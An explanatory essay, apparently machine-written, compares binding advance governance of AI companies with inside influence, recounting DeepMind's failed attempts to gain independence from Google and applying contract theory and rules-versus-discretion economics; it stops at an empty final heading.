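# Binding governance agreed in advance or influence from inside: how AI companies can be kept to safety

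## What is a trustless governance structure, and what is the alternative?

A few companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable AI systems. Within the law, they decide how thoroughly to test a new model, when to release it, and who may use it for what. The founders of all three said early on that the technology could do great harm. People inside and outside the companies have therefore looked for ways to keep the companies acting on that concern if investors and competitors later pressure them not to.

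A trustless governance structure binds a company in advance through independent boards, trusts, charters or written policies. It is meant to make the company act safely even if nobody can trust the people in charge. The term is used by Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. The alternative is inside influence, the power to affect decisions that comes from holding a post in the company and having the trust of colleagues there. Hassabis spent years pursuing a trustless structure and now defends inside influence.

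### Hassabis's verdict

He gave his reasons to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby in 2024 and 2025, and Mallaby published them in March 2026 in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind. By then DeepMind's long attempt to bind Google had come to nothing. The verdict contains four claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false:

1. A governance board would probably have failed "when it came to the crunch".
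2. Bright lines drawn years ahead will turn out to be in the wrong places.
3. Negotiating a trustless structure damages trust that would have been useful.
4. Someone at the table can help decide safety questions as they arise.

The first claim is ambiguous because a board can fail in different ways. The owner may ignore or dissolve it, which is a defect in its powers that better legal drafting might fix. Its members may also misjudge the situation or lose their nerve while its powers are intact, and legal drafting can do little to prevent that.

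The second claim, that rules become outdated, applies to bright lines and other advance commitments, meaning rules, contract terms or published policies that state now what a company will do in some later situation. Economists call an agreement that cannot list every future situation an incomplete contract, and the right to decide whatever it leaves open residual control. A board with broad discretion largely avoids this problem because it can consider the facts at the time. Hassabis therefore needs both claims, because a board is the obvious remedy for outdated rules and he thinks a board would not hold either.

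His third claim is that trying to negotiate such a structure erodes goodwill. This is plausible when two sides spend years planning for each other's bad faith, but the evidence from DeepMind is thin. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong notes significant tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. This was in the middle of the negotiations, but the reviewer connects the tension with Pichai's shorter-term view of what AI could do. The relationship may also have been poor already, making the talks seem necessary.

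The positive case depends on the fourth claim, which holds only if the person keeps their seat and the others at the table listen.

Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, also judged the negotiations futile. His opinion deserves some weight because, according to the same reviewer, he was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. But his and Hassabis's views both come from one negotiation with a company that already owned DeepMind, so their agreement is weak evidence about a structure that founders set up before taking outside money.

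Mallaby, talking to the law professor Jack Goldsmith, summarised the seat-at-the-table argument as "trust me" and called it "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world" (Goldsmith, in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*). He added, in Hassabis's favour, that if Hassabis resigned and became a professor, the race between the laboratories would carry on and the world would be no safer. That is a decent argument for staying in the post, but it leaves open whether the person who stays should also be bound by governance agreed in advance.

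### The case for binding in advance

Even if Hassabis is entirely sincere, that hardly weakens the case against relying on him or anyone else in his position, because sincerity is only one of the things that have to last.

People's priorities can change. Mallaby told Goldsmith that Sam Altman may have been sincere when he helped found OpenAI in 2015 for the sake of safety, but that the desire to win the race has since overwhelmed any wish to slow down. People can also leave their roles. In August 2026 Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind to a successor who reports to Pichai, and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. And people who stay can lose the argument. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models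 for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, but he failed and resigned, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

Insiders also have the least influence when the public most needs them. Caution is easy while a laboratory has no product and no close rival. It becomes harder when a competitor is about to take the market, which is also when the company has most reason to skip a test or rush a release. DeepMind's history fits this pattern. In Faster, Please!'s *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'*, Mallaby says that before 2022 Hassabis was free to choose his projects, and chose protein folding. Once OpenAI's ChatGPT took off at the end of that year, every laboratory had to build a competitor. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime".

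Hassabis, the leading defender of inside influence, has himself continued to describe the conditions under which it is least likely to work. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) reported that he spoke of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom among the top laboratories.

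The public also can't easily tell an executive who does a great deal of good in private from one who does none, so it has little to go on except character. Mallaby credits Hassabis with two important acts for safety: a long, secret struggle for an oversight board, and a suggestion in 2023 to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that he convene an international discussion of AI safety. Mallaby learned of both from other people.

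None of this proves that a binding structure would do better. Inside influence can be fragile and boards can also be useless, so advocates of governance agreed in advance still have to give an example of a structure that stayed binding.

Hassabis seems to accept much of the opposing case, at least for the whole industry. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he asked the United States to set up an outside standards body for the most capable models. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. He told The Economist, in *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, that it must be "not just an industry body". So he objects to trustless structures inside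 a single company but favours binding rules from outside.

Hassabis's proposal addresses his own complaint about bright lines, since the new body would revise its tests, perhaps every quarter. It is less clear how the proposal addresses his complaint about boards. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants a majority of independent members on the body's board, yet he thinks independent oversight would have failed at Google. Presumably the difference is that the government would back this board and no laboratory could dissolve it, which would make the power to overrule a board more important than its membership.

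Mallaby now holds a similar position. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), an interview from September, he wants regulation as soon as possible. Infobae's *Sebastian Mallaby advirtió que la humanidad atraviesa un momento de peligro* (2026) reports that he has in mind a self-regulatory body created by the United States rather than a conventional state regulator.

### The binding devices

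The devices that people use to bind a company differ mainly in who can undo them. Roughly from the easiest for management to escape to the hardest, they are:

- Safety policies. These are a company's published documents on how it tests its most capable models and what safeguards it will apply. The company writes the policy and can rewrite it. Google DeepMind has had one since 2024; Google DeepMind (2025) set out a revision that September and added another in April 2026, with new capability levels meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. Its head of frontier policy, Owen Larter, treats revision as normal: in Hindustan Times' *AI governance is never a solved problem*, he calls governance "an ongoing journey".

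- Contract clauses. A company promises something to another party, for instance that it will keep a technology out of military use. The other party can go to court, provided it is still independent enough to want to. The DeepMind founders who obtained Google's promises in 2014 became Google employees the moment the sale closed.

- Charters. A company's founding document can fix a purpose or reserve certain powers. Directors and shareholders, acting together, can normally amend it.

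- Board seats for people independent of management and investors. Such directors vote on whatever comes up, so they need no foresight from the people who drafted the rules. Their independence lasts as long as the people who appoint them want it to.

- Trusts and nonprofit parents. A separate body chooses some or all of the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of its board. Some arrangements contain an investor override, a provision that lets a large enough majority of shareholders remove or disband the body.

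- Law. A company can lobby against a statute or break it, but cannot repeal it. The European Union, California and New York all now have rules that reach the most advanced models.

Independent directors, trustees and nonprofit parents count as mission guardians if they have the power to put the company's stated purpose above its investors' profit. Many boards and advisory councils with impressive members lack this power.

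### Who can remove whom

Binding structures and inside influence both put people in the meetings where a company makes decisions. A trustee's appointee and a well-meaning executive may attend the same meeting and hold the same views, but they differ in who can remove them.

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive has authority over everyone below. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason. The main exception is a board whose members serve staggered terms, where shareholders usually have to show cause. A wholly owned subsidiary has just one shareholder, its parent, so its leaders serve for as long as the parent's management wants them. A trust like Anthropic's gives someone other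 than the investors the right to choose directors, and an investor override gives investors back control over that choice.

Inside influence takes several forms, each at a different place in this chain. Founder control is the most secure, particularly where founders hold shares with extra votes, as Google's do, because nobody can outvote them or hold them to their promises. Executives have direct authority over research, hiring and releases, but a superior can quickly take it away. Ordinary board members have a vote but depend on the shareholders for their seats. Staff can apply pressure through petitions, refusals to work on a project or threats to resign together, which has no legal right behind it and works because of the cost of replacing the people who leave.

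Several AI companies have also become public benefit corporations, a status that is easy to overrate. The form has existed in Delaware since August 2013, according to H2O's open legal casebook *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under the Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2021), such a corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law does not require them to put the public benefit first. Directors therefore have good legal protection if they delay a lucrative product for safety's sake, but probably also if they release it after weighing the risks.

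Few people can enforce the duty. Under Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $100 billion, 2% is a $2 billion stake. Someone harmed by the company's product cannot bring this kind of suit without owning shares. Under this corporate form, shareholders still choose and can remove the directors who do the balancing, unless the charter provides otherwise.

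### Three tests

Three questions apply equally to a trust, a policy, a chief scientist and a petition:

1. Did the arrangement change a costly decision? Costly means that the company gave something up, such as a contract, a launch date or a lead over a rival.
2. Did it survive a change of people or incentives?
3. Who could remove it, and did they?

Answering the first question requires knowing what the company would have done anyway, which companies seldom publish. Insiders' influence is also harder to document than a board's. A formal veto leaves minutes and often causes a public dispute, while an executive who privately stops a bad project may leave no record. A thin record is therefore weaker evidence against an executive than against a board, though it is not evidence in the executive's favour.

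The second question is too easy a test for an arrangement that nobody has challenged. A trust that has never opposed management will survive any number of new chief executives, so its survival is little evidence of its strength. Survival is informative when the arrangement has already cost somebody money.

Companies often keep private the documents that would answer the third question, such as shareholder agreements and the terms that set the exact majority needed for an override. The answer matters even if nobody has used the power, because trustees or executives who know who can dismiss them may give way without being asked.

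## What happened when DeepMind tried to bind Google in advance?

DeepMind's founders spent at least four years trying to put their company under a structure that Google could not undo, but Google never let one take effect. The fullest account is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which is based on long access to Hassabis. Other journalists had published parts of the story earlier, from different sources, and they contradict Mallaby on some points.

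### What Google accepted in 2014

When Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, its founders set two conditions, according to *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues. The technology could not be used for military purposes, and DeepMind's artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can, had to be put under an independent board of technologists and ethicists. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not accept the conditions, so the founders sold to Google for $650 million. They accepted a smaller payout to get these terms, which suggests that they took the conditions seriously.

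*DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by Hal Hodson in The Economist's magazine 1843, described the legal form of the promise about AGI. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. One of Hodson's sources thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

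DeepMind's founders later spent years asking Google for legal control over their most important technology, which they would have had little reason to do if they already had firm control. Hodson's source may have overrated the agreement. Or the agreement may have been strong but narrow, because it covered a technology that nobody had yet built. Until someone built it, Google could decide most things that mattered, such as DeepMind's budget and which products its research went into.

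### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met on 14 August 2015 at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in a conference room next to his office. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a longer text of the New York Times investigation, names many of those present. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came with its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The outsiders included Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale; the technology investor Reid Hoffman; and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival.

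In a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", Suleyman warned that AI could spread disinformation and destroy so many jobs that the public would turn on Google. He argued that Google would need to share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it took away. The reporters mention no vote or decision, and the board never met again.

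In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson (2023) also describes this as the council's only meeting, and writes that Musk left it thinking the council was a sham. His chronology is shaky, though, because he says Musk responded to the meeting by taking his worries to President Obama in May 2015, three months before the Times reporters say the meeting took place.

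Musk was an odd choice as an independent overseer. Isaacson writes that Musk had tried to arrange financing to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and had told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. By the end of 2015 Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, with Hoffman among its funders. From Google's perspective, DeepMind had just reported on its work to two people who were about to back a competitor. Google's executives had their own reasons for disliking outside oversight, but this gave them a more defensible one, because members who are independent of a company's owner can still stand to gain if the company does badly.

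The meeting is a poor test of what an ethics board can do, because this board had authority over AGI, which did not exist, so its members had nothing to decide. But it does show that Google could let a board lapse without dissolving it by never holding a second meeting, and nobody seems to have been able to make Google hold one.

### Project Mario

The founders then tried to change DeepMind's structure, an effort code-named Project Mario. A reorganisation at Google seemed to have helped their chances. In 2015 Google created a holding company, Alphabet, to own both Google and its more speculative ventures. Page ran Alphabet and Pichai ran Google. Hodson describes Page as the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, and as a sympathiser who had said early in his career that he built Google to found an AI company.

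According to Mallaby, the founders proposed a board of nine: three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Each side would have needed two of the independents for a majority. That was a large gain for DeepMind, but Alphabet, which owned all the shares and covered the losses, could have been outvoted on any decision about its own property. Whoever chose the independents would have held much of the power.

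By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that normally isn't binding until lawyers turn it into full contracts. Pichai objected that AI was central to Google. This was a serious objection, because he wanted AI in everything Google sold and DeepMind had many of the best people in the field. It is easier for an owner to be generous with a research outfit that has little to do with its business.

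DeepMind's success made the problem worse. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected. The win made Hassabis and his staff more valuable to Google, which strengthened any threat to leave but also gave Google more to lose by letting them go. Parmy Olson, who covered the talks for the Wall Street Journal and later wrote *Supremacy*, gives DeepMind's increased value as a reason separation became so difficult. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of her book, Google realised that DeepMind was now worth far more than the $650 million it had paid.

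Google owned DeepMind, so it could refuse anything that needed a legal change, while the only leverage DeepMind's people had was that they could quit. Hodson thought this leverage was considerable, since many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Google would rather employ them than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But to use the threat of leaving, the founders needed somewhere to go and a way to pay for it.

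Mallaby reports that DeepMind's leaders hoped to leave Google with $5 billion of outside money, and that Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. The money would have had to cover DeepMind's losses, which Hodson reports were £282 million in 2017, even after it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. In 2019 it lost £477 million, or around $660 million, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). At the 2019 rate, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted about 18 months and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years. Both estimates are generous, because losses were rising and an independent DeepMind might also have lost Alphabet as a customer.

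The money would not have settled who controlled DeepMind either. Investors who put in $5 billion would have wanted rights of their own, and the founders would have had to bind them too. The founders may also have been unable to take much with them. Hodson reports that the agreement made at the sale was meant to stop Google from taking unilateral control of DeepMind's intellectual property, which is considerably weaker than giving the founders a right to leave with it.

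### The reversal of 2017 and the offer of 2018

Mallaby writes that DeepMind's leaders even announced the new arrangement to their staff in 2017, and that Google then reversed it. An announcement like that is also a kind of commitment device. Once hundreds of employees have heard that their company will be independent, an owner who backs out risks losing some of them, but Google evidently thought it could bear that risk.

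ABS News Service gives a different account of how Google handled that year. According to its report, the founders tried to break away, Google responded by raising salaries and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. This account is much less flattering to the founders than one of years of principled negotiation.

Both accounts can be true, and the founders do not seem to have been bought off completely. Mallaby reports that they were negotiating again in 2018, and the Wall Street Journal reports that talks continued for years after that. But higher pay would have weakened their position however they felt about it. Their threat depended on staff leaving with them, and the more unvested shares employees held, the more money they would lose by leaving. A source close to the company also told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave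 with everything they had earned from the sale.

A second term sheet, in 2018, provided for $15 billion over ten years, Mallaby reports. That was three times what the founders had hoped to raise outside Google, and the annual $1.5 billion was more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. On paper, the deal offered both money and a degree of independence, and the founders had no comparable offer from anyone else.

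If Google had signed the agreement, the funding would have run until about 2028, and the cost of staying at the front of the field has risen steeply since 2018. Metz and colleagues note that by 2023 the two-year-old Anthropic had accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. That total equals four years of DeepMind's proposed allowance. An independent DeepMind would probably have had to ask for more money well before the ten years were up. Google could then have asked for some of its control back, a risk that any structure with a single funder faces whenever it needs more money.

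### How the talks ended

In Mallaby's account, the negotiations collapsed in 2019. Page stepped down as head of Alphabet that December. His successor, Pichai, had objected to DeepMind's independence and now ran both Alphabet and Google. DeepMind also lost whatever protection Page's sympathy had given it.

The Wall Street Journal dated the end of the talks later. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes its report that DeepMind told staff in late April 2021 that Google had called them off. Hassabis gave staff the news on a video call. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use among the ideas DeepMind's managers had put forward. The founders had reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to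 build.

The two-year gap may mean only that serious negotiation ended in 2019 and nobody told the staff. Weaker proposals may also have remained under discussion after the ambitious ones failed. No published account settles what happened. If the staff spent two years believing in a plan their leaders had abandoned, that counts against the idea that trust inside a company can replace formal rules.

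According to The Verge's summary of Olson's report, Google told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense after all the money Google had invested. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and that it kept its "operational autonomy".

DeepMind got an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives instead of independent oversight. Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review body. The founders had wanted a nine-member board with three seats for Alphabet. The Verge noted that the Journal's report did not mention the original Ethics Board, so that board's fate was unclear even then.

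DeepMind has since moved closer to its parent, Alphabet. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026, engineers said the lab was losing some of its remaining separation from Alphabet. Google said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

The sources agree that the founders wanted independent control over their most powerful technology, that Google refused, and that Google's own executives took over the oversight. Their agreement carries some weight because they have different biases. Hassabis, who stayed, has a reason to favor the view that no structure would have worked. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymous, but not to Hassabis, who declined to be interviewed. The staff who talked to the Journal may have been disappointed in both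 Google and their own leaders. Google's side is the least documented, because Pichai and Page have said very little about it in public. They may have had better reasons for refusing than the newspapers reported.

### Two outside panels that did exist

While these talks went on, DeepMind and Google each set up a panel of outsiders. In February 2016 Suleyman had started a health division, DeepMind Health. Its main product, Streams, was meant to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Streams needed confidential patient records, so Suleyman asked well-known figures from British health care and technology to review the division's work as members of DeepMind's panel, the Independent Review Panel.

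One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board and vote, but Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members had no duty of confidentiality and could say whatever they liked in public.

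Huppert has a point, since a director who finds something wrong usually has to keep quiet about it, while a panel member with no such duty can go to the newspapers. But publicity works only on a company that fears it, and the panel's opinion soon made no visible difference to the decision to move DeepMind Health into Google. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that DeepMind Health would join it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Two years earlier Suleyman had promised that nobody would ever link patient data with Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for its other products.

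The panel did not last long after the takeover. Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes disputes over how effective the panel had been.

Google's own panel was even shorter-lived. In spring 2019 the company named an external AI ethics council of eight members, who were to meet four times that year. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) lists some of the questions the council was to consider, including military uses of AI, discriminatory algorithms, and how AI can help authoritarian states. Several of the appointments caused an outcry, and Google cancelled the council after barely more than a week, saying it was "going back to the drawing board". AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) notes that the council had not yet held its first meeting.

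Mallaby places these closures in the same series of failures as the talks with Google, and they seem to support Hassabis's view that oversight boards do not work. Critics blamed the boards' design. Bracken complained that the health panel had too little power and proposed giving it more. Olson, in Shortform's summary, treats such bodies as technology companies' failed attempts to regulate themselves, which puts the blame on the companies.

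The critics have the stronger argument, at least about the health panel. The panel could only publish its opinion. It had no vote on the transfer to Google and could not prevent its own closure, so its record gives little reason to think that a panel with a vote would have done no better. In the same affair, the British information commissioner, a regulator that had legal powers and that Google could not disband, found that one of DeepMind's partner hospitals had broken the law in its handling of patient data.

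The ethics council is harder to use as evidence for either side. It never gave any advice, so we don't know how good its advice would have been. It does point to the difficulty of choosing members people will accept, which more power would not have solved and might have made worse. When a company picks its own overseers, people will ask why it chose them, and the more the overseers can block, the more people will fight over who they are. Choosing the three independent members of DeepMind's proposed board would have led to the same fight.

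### What nobody got to test

DeepMind's history can't confirm Hassabis's view that a governance board would probably have failed, because the board he had in mind never met. No independent majority ever told Google to delay a product, so nobody knows how the board's members or Google would have behaved. The history does show that once an owner has bought a company and sees its own future in that company's technology, it will not readily give up control.

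Google let the first board lapse, reversed an announcement that DeepMind's staff had already heard, and dropped a term sheet. A company that behaves like this in negotiations would presumably look for ways around a board too. That should lower confidence in a board that relied on Google's goodwill. Google's conduct is weaker evidence against a board with its own legal rights, since those rights exist for use against an unwilling owner.

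The nine-member board probably would not have had such rights. DeepMind was an English company, and English law, like Delaware's, lets a majority of shareholders remove a director. Shareholders with three-quarters of the votes can also rewrite the articles, the company's internal constitution. Founders can entrench an article to make it harder to change, but shareholders can still change it if they all agree, and DeepMind had only one shareholder. Alphabet could therefore have accepted the board and later abolished it. To bind Alphabet, the deal would have had to give an outside body either a share with a veto or a contract it could enforce in court.

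### Could terms fixed before the sale have held?

The founders' best chance of getting something like that was in 2013, before they sold. Two of the richest companies in the world wanted DeepMind. Hodson writes that Hassabis did not need to sell, because the company had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by making games. Musk was also trying to arrange other financing. But Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis felt he had no choice but to sell once large companies started paying tens of millions of dollars for a handful of researchers. Even so, he could have refused either buyer, which he could not do from 2014 onwards.

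He did use that position, but securing terms early was not enough. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was fixed before the sale and carefully drafted by lawyers, yet its board met only once.

The agreement's most likely weakness is that nobody outside Google could enforce it once Google owned DeepMind, the other party. The founders could perhaps have sued as individuals, but that would have damaged their relations with the employer that paid for all their research. A charity or trust with its own money and lawyers would have been freer to act. It could have owned the patents and code and licensed them to Google on conditions, or held a single share with a veto over changes to the articles. The agreement could also have set a minimum number of meetings a year and the consequences if Google failed to hold them.

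Google would probably have paid less on those terms or walked away. Facebook refused even the milder ones. Google may have accepted them partly because they didn't restrict it right away, since the board would have authority over a technology that might be decades off. A trust that owned the code would have restricted Google at once. The founders would also have had to persuade their investors, who stood to make about fifty times their money from the sale as it was. Stronger terms were possible, but the founders would have had to be willing to accept a lower price and perhaps lose the sale.

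Even a trustee with strong powers would have faced a problem with the wording. The Ethics Board's control began when DeepMind created AGI, and researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. Google would have had a strong incentive to say that DeepMind had not created it yet.

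## Why do rules written in advance go wrong, and when are they still worth having?

People who draft a contract or a policy can't foresee everything that will matter in ten years. The doubt over what would count as AGI is an extreme case of this problem, and Hassabis's complaint about bright lines is a version of it. Still, people often bind themselves to rules they know will be imperfect, and economists can explain why that is sometimes sensible.

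### Who decides what a contract leaves out

In the summer of 1983 the economists Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman tried to work out why one company would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Formal theory at the time dealt only with complete contracts, which cover everything that can happen. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls how they realized that real contracts are vague and leave out important things, so it matters who holds residual control, the right to decide what the contract doesn't settle.

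Grossman and Hart's 1986 article *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. Owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. When one company buys those rights, another loses them. Hart and John Moore later extended the theory to many assets and many workers.

Hart's standard example is a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in the contract. Ten years later, the impurity that matters is ash. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to deliver it. The two sides can renegotiate, but the mine can demand a high price because the plant has no other cheap supplier, a problem economists call hold-up. If the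 plant had bought the mine, it could have ordered cleaner coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would have had less reason to look for better ways to run it, since the new owner could veto any idea or take most of the gain from it.

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 corresponds to buying the mine in Hart's example. Hart adds that buying the mine is worth much less if nobody can replace its manager, because the manager can still threaten to leave. This qualification fits DeepMind and its researchers well.

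Even a long contract can leave important things open. American governments write elaborate contracts with private prison companies that cover food, hygiene, health care and education, but Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that these contracts leave the guards' use of force and the quality of the staff largely open. A contractor can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaking any term, and Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent than public ones. An AI company could likewise run every test its safety policy lists while putting less time and skill into them.

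In Hart's early models, renegotiation is mostly beneficial. Both sides can see what the contract left out, and they agree on new terms that suit them both. This is less reassuring when the contract is about safety, because the people a reckless release would hurt have no part in the negotiation. If a founder and an investor both stand to gain from a launch, they can easily agree to delete the clause that forbids it.

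A contract can also specify who decides without specifying what they should do. Hart reports that Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found venture capital deals often work this way. If a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a set level, the investor gets control of the board. If the company does very well, the investor gives up most control rights. An AI company could similarly let independent directors decide whether to release any model that scored above a set level on a test of dangerous abilities. The drafters would have to foresee the trigger but not the right response to it. However, both sides must be able to verify that the trigger has been met. An accountant can establish a company's net worth, but no one has a comparable procedure for determining whether a system is AGI.

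### Why a free hand can lead to worse results

The obvious remedy for gaps in rules is to let a capable person decide when the time comes. The economist Stanley Fischer explains that until 1977, discretion seemed better than rules to economists who studied government policy, because a policymaker who was free to choose could always do whatever a good rule would have required.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the flaw in this argument. The plan that is best beforehand may stop being best once other people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott called this the inconsistency of optimal plans, and economists now usually call it time inconsistency.

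One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there and the government spends nothing on dams, so the government announces that it will build no dams. But people can see that once enough houses stand on the plain, it will make sense for the government to protect them. They build, and the government pays for the dams after all. The official who approves the dams is well informed and means well, but the result is still worse than if the government had been able to bind itself to its announcement.

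The problem does not require anyone to be greedy or weak. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it can arise even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. According to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, it arises because policymakers deal with people who try to predict what they will do. The same article applies the idea to bank regulation. A government may swear never to rescue a bank, but in a crisis a rescue often looks better than a collapse, and bankers who expect a rescue will take more risks.

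The same argument applies to an AI company that promises to stop if a model proves too dangerous. The promise helps the company straight away, because researchers who care about safety come to work there and legislators may feel less need to act. Once the company has these benefits, it gains less from keeping its word but would still lose as much by stopping. A sincere chief executive might then conclude that going ahead is best on balance. Anyone who foresaw this would not believe the promise, so a company that means what it says has a selfish reason to want to be bound.

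An insider who sees a danger but gives in to a superior fails in a cruder way than Kydland and Prescott's official, whose aims stay the same throughout. The insider loses either the argument or the nerve to continue it. Neither of them fails for lack of information. This is a problem for the case for influence from inside, because its main advantage is that an insider knows more than the people who wrote the rules.

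### A worked illustration

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, pausing the release of a safe one causes a loss of 10, and a correct decision causes no loss.

A rule written years earlier is right 70% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. Its expected loss is 8.4, made up of 6 from missed dangers (0.2 × 0.3 × 100) and 2.4 from needless pauses (0.8 × 0.3 × 10).

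The insider in this example always recognises the danger, never pauses needlessly, and gives in to pressure with probability *b*. The insider's expected loss is 0.2 × *b* × 100, or 20*b*. The rule is wrong nearly a third of the time, but it is still the better choice if *b* is above 0.42.

This assumes that the company obeys the rule. If it drops the rule half the times the rule would force a pause, the loss from real dangers rises by 7 and the loss from needless pauses falls by 1.2. The total loss rises to 14.2, and the rule is the better choice only if *b* is above 0.71.

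| Arrangement | Loss from real dangers | Loss from needless pauses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go ahead | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Always pause | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rule, always obeyed | 6 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Rule, dropped half the time | 13 | 1.2 | 14.2 |
| Insider alone | 20*b* | 0 | 20*b* |
| Rule, plus an insider who can add pauses | 6*b* | 2.4 | 2.4 + 6*b* |

A rule is worth having only if someone other than the insider holds the right to waive it. Suppose the company drops the rule exactly as often as the insider would give in, which is likely if the same person decides both. The rule's loss is then 8.4 + 11.6*b*, which is more than the insider's loss of 20*b* for every value of *b* below 1. The rule does worse because it brings its own mistakes and adds no resistance to pressure.

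The table also shows why a rule shouldn't be judged on accuracy alone. Pausing every time loses 8, slightly less than following the rule, because a missed danger is ten times as bad as a needless pause. On these numbers, drafters should accept more false alarms. A rule that catches 90% of real dangers but also pauses half of the harmless releases is right only 58% of the time, yet it loses just 6. But a company will be more tempted to drop a rule that often raises false alarms.

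The last row combines the two approaches: the rule sets a minimum, and the insider may add a pause but may not cancel one. If the rule holds, the combination does better than the rule alone for any *b* below 1, and better than the insider alone once *b* exceeds about 0.17. On these numbers, binding a company and having good people inside it are only partly alternatives.

The example favours the insider by assuming that they never miss a danger. Milton Friedman argued for a fixed rule on money growth by attacking that kind of assumption. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, he argued that officials have imperfect information and tools, so even their best-intentioned efforts could destabilise the economy. If the insider overlooks one real danger in five, the break-even value of *b* falls from 0.42 to about 0.28.

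### Does binding people damage trust?

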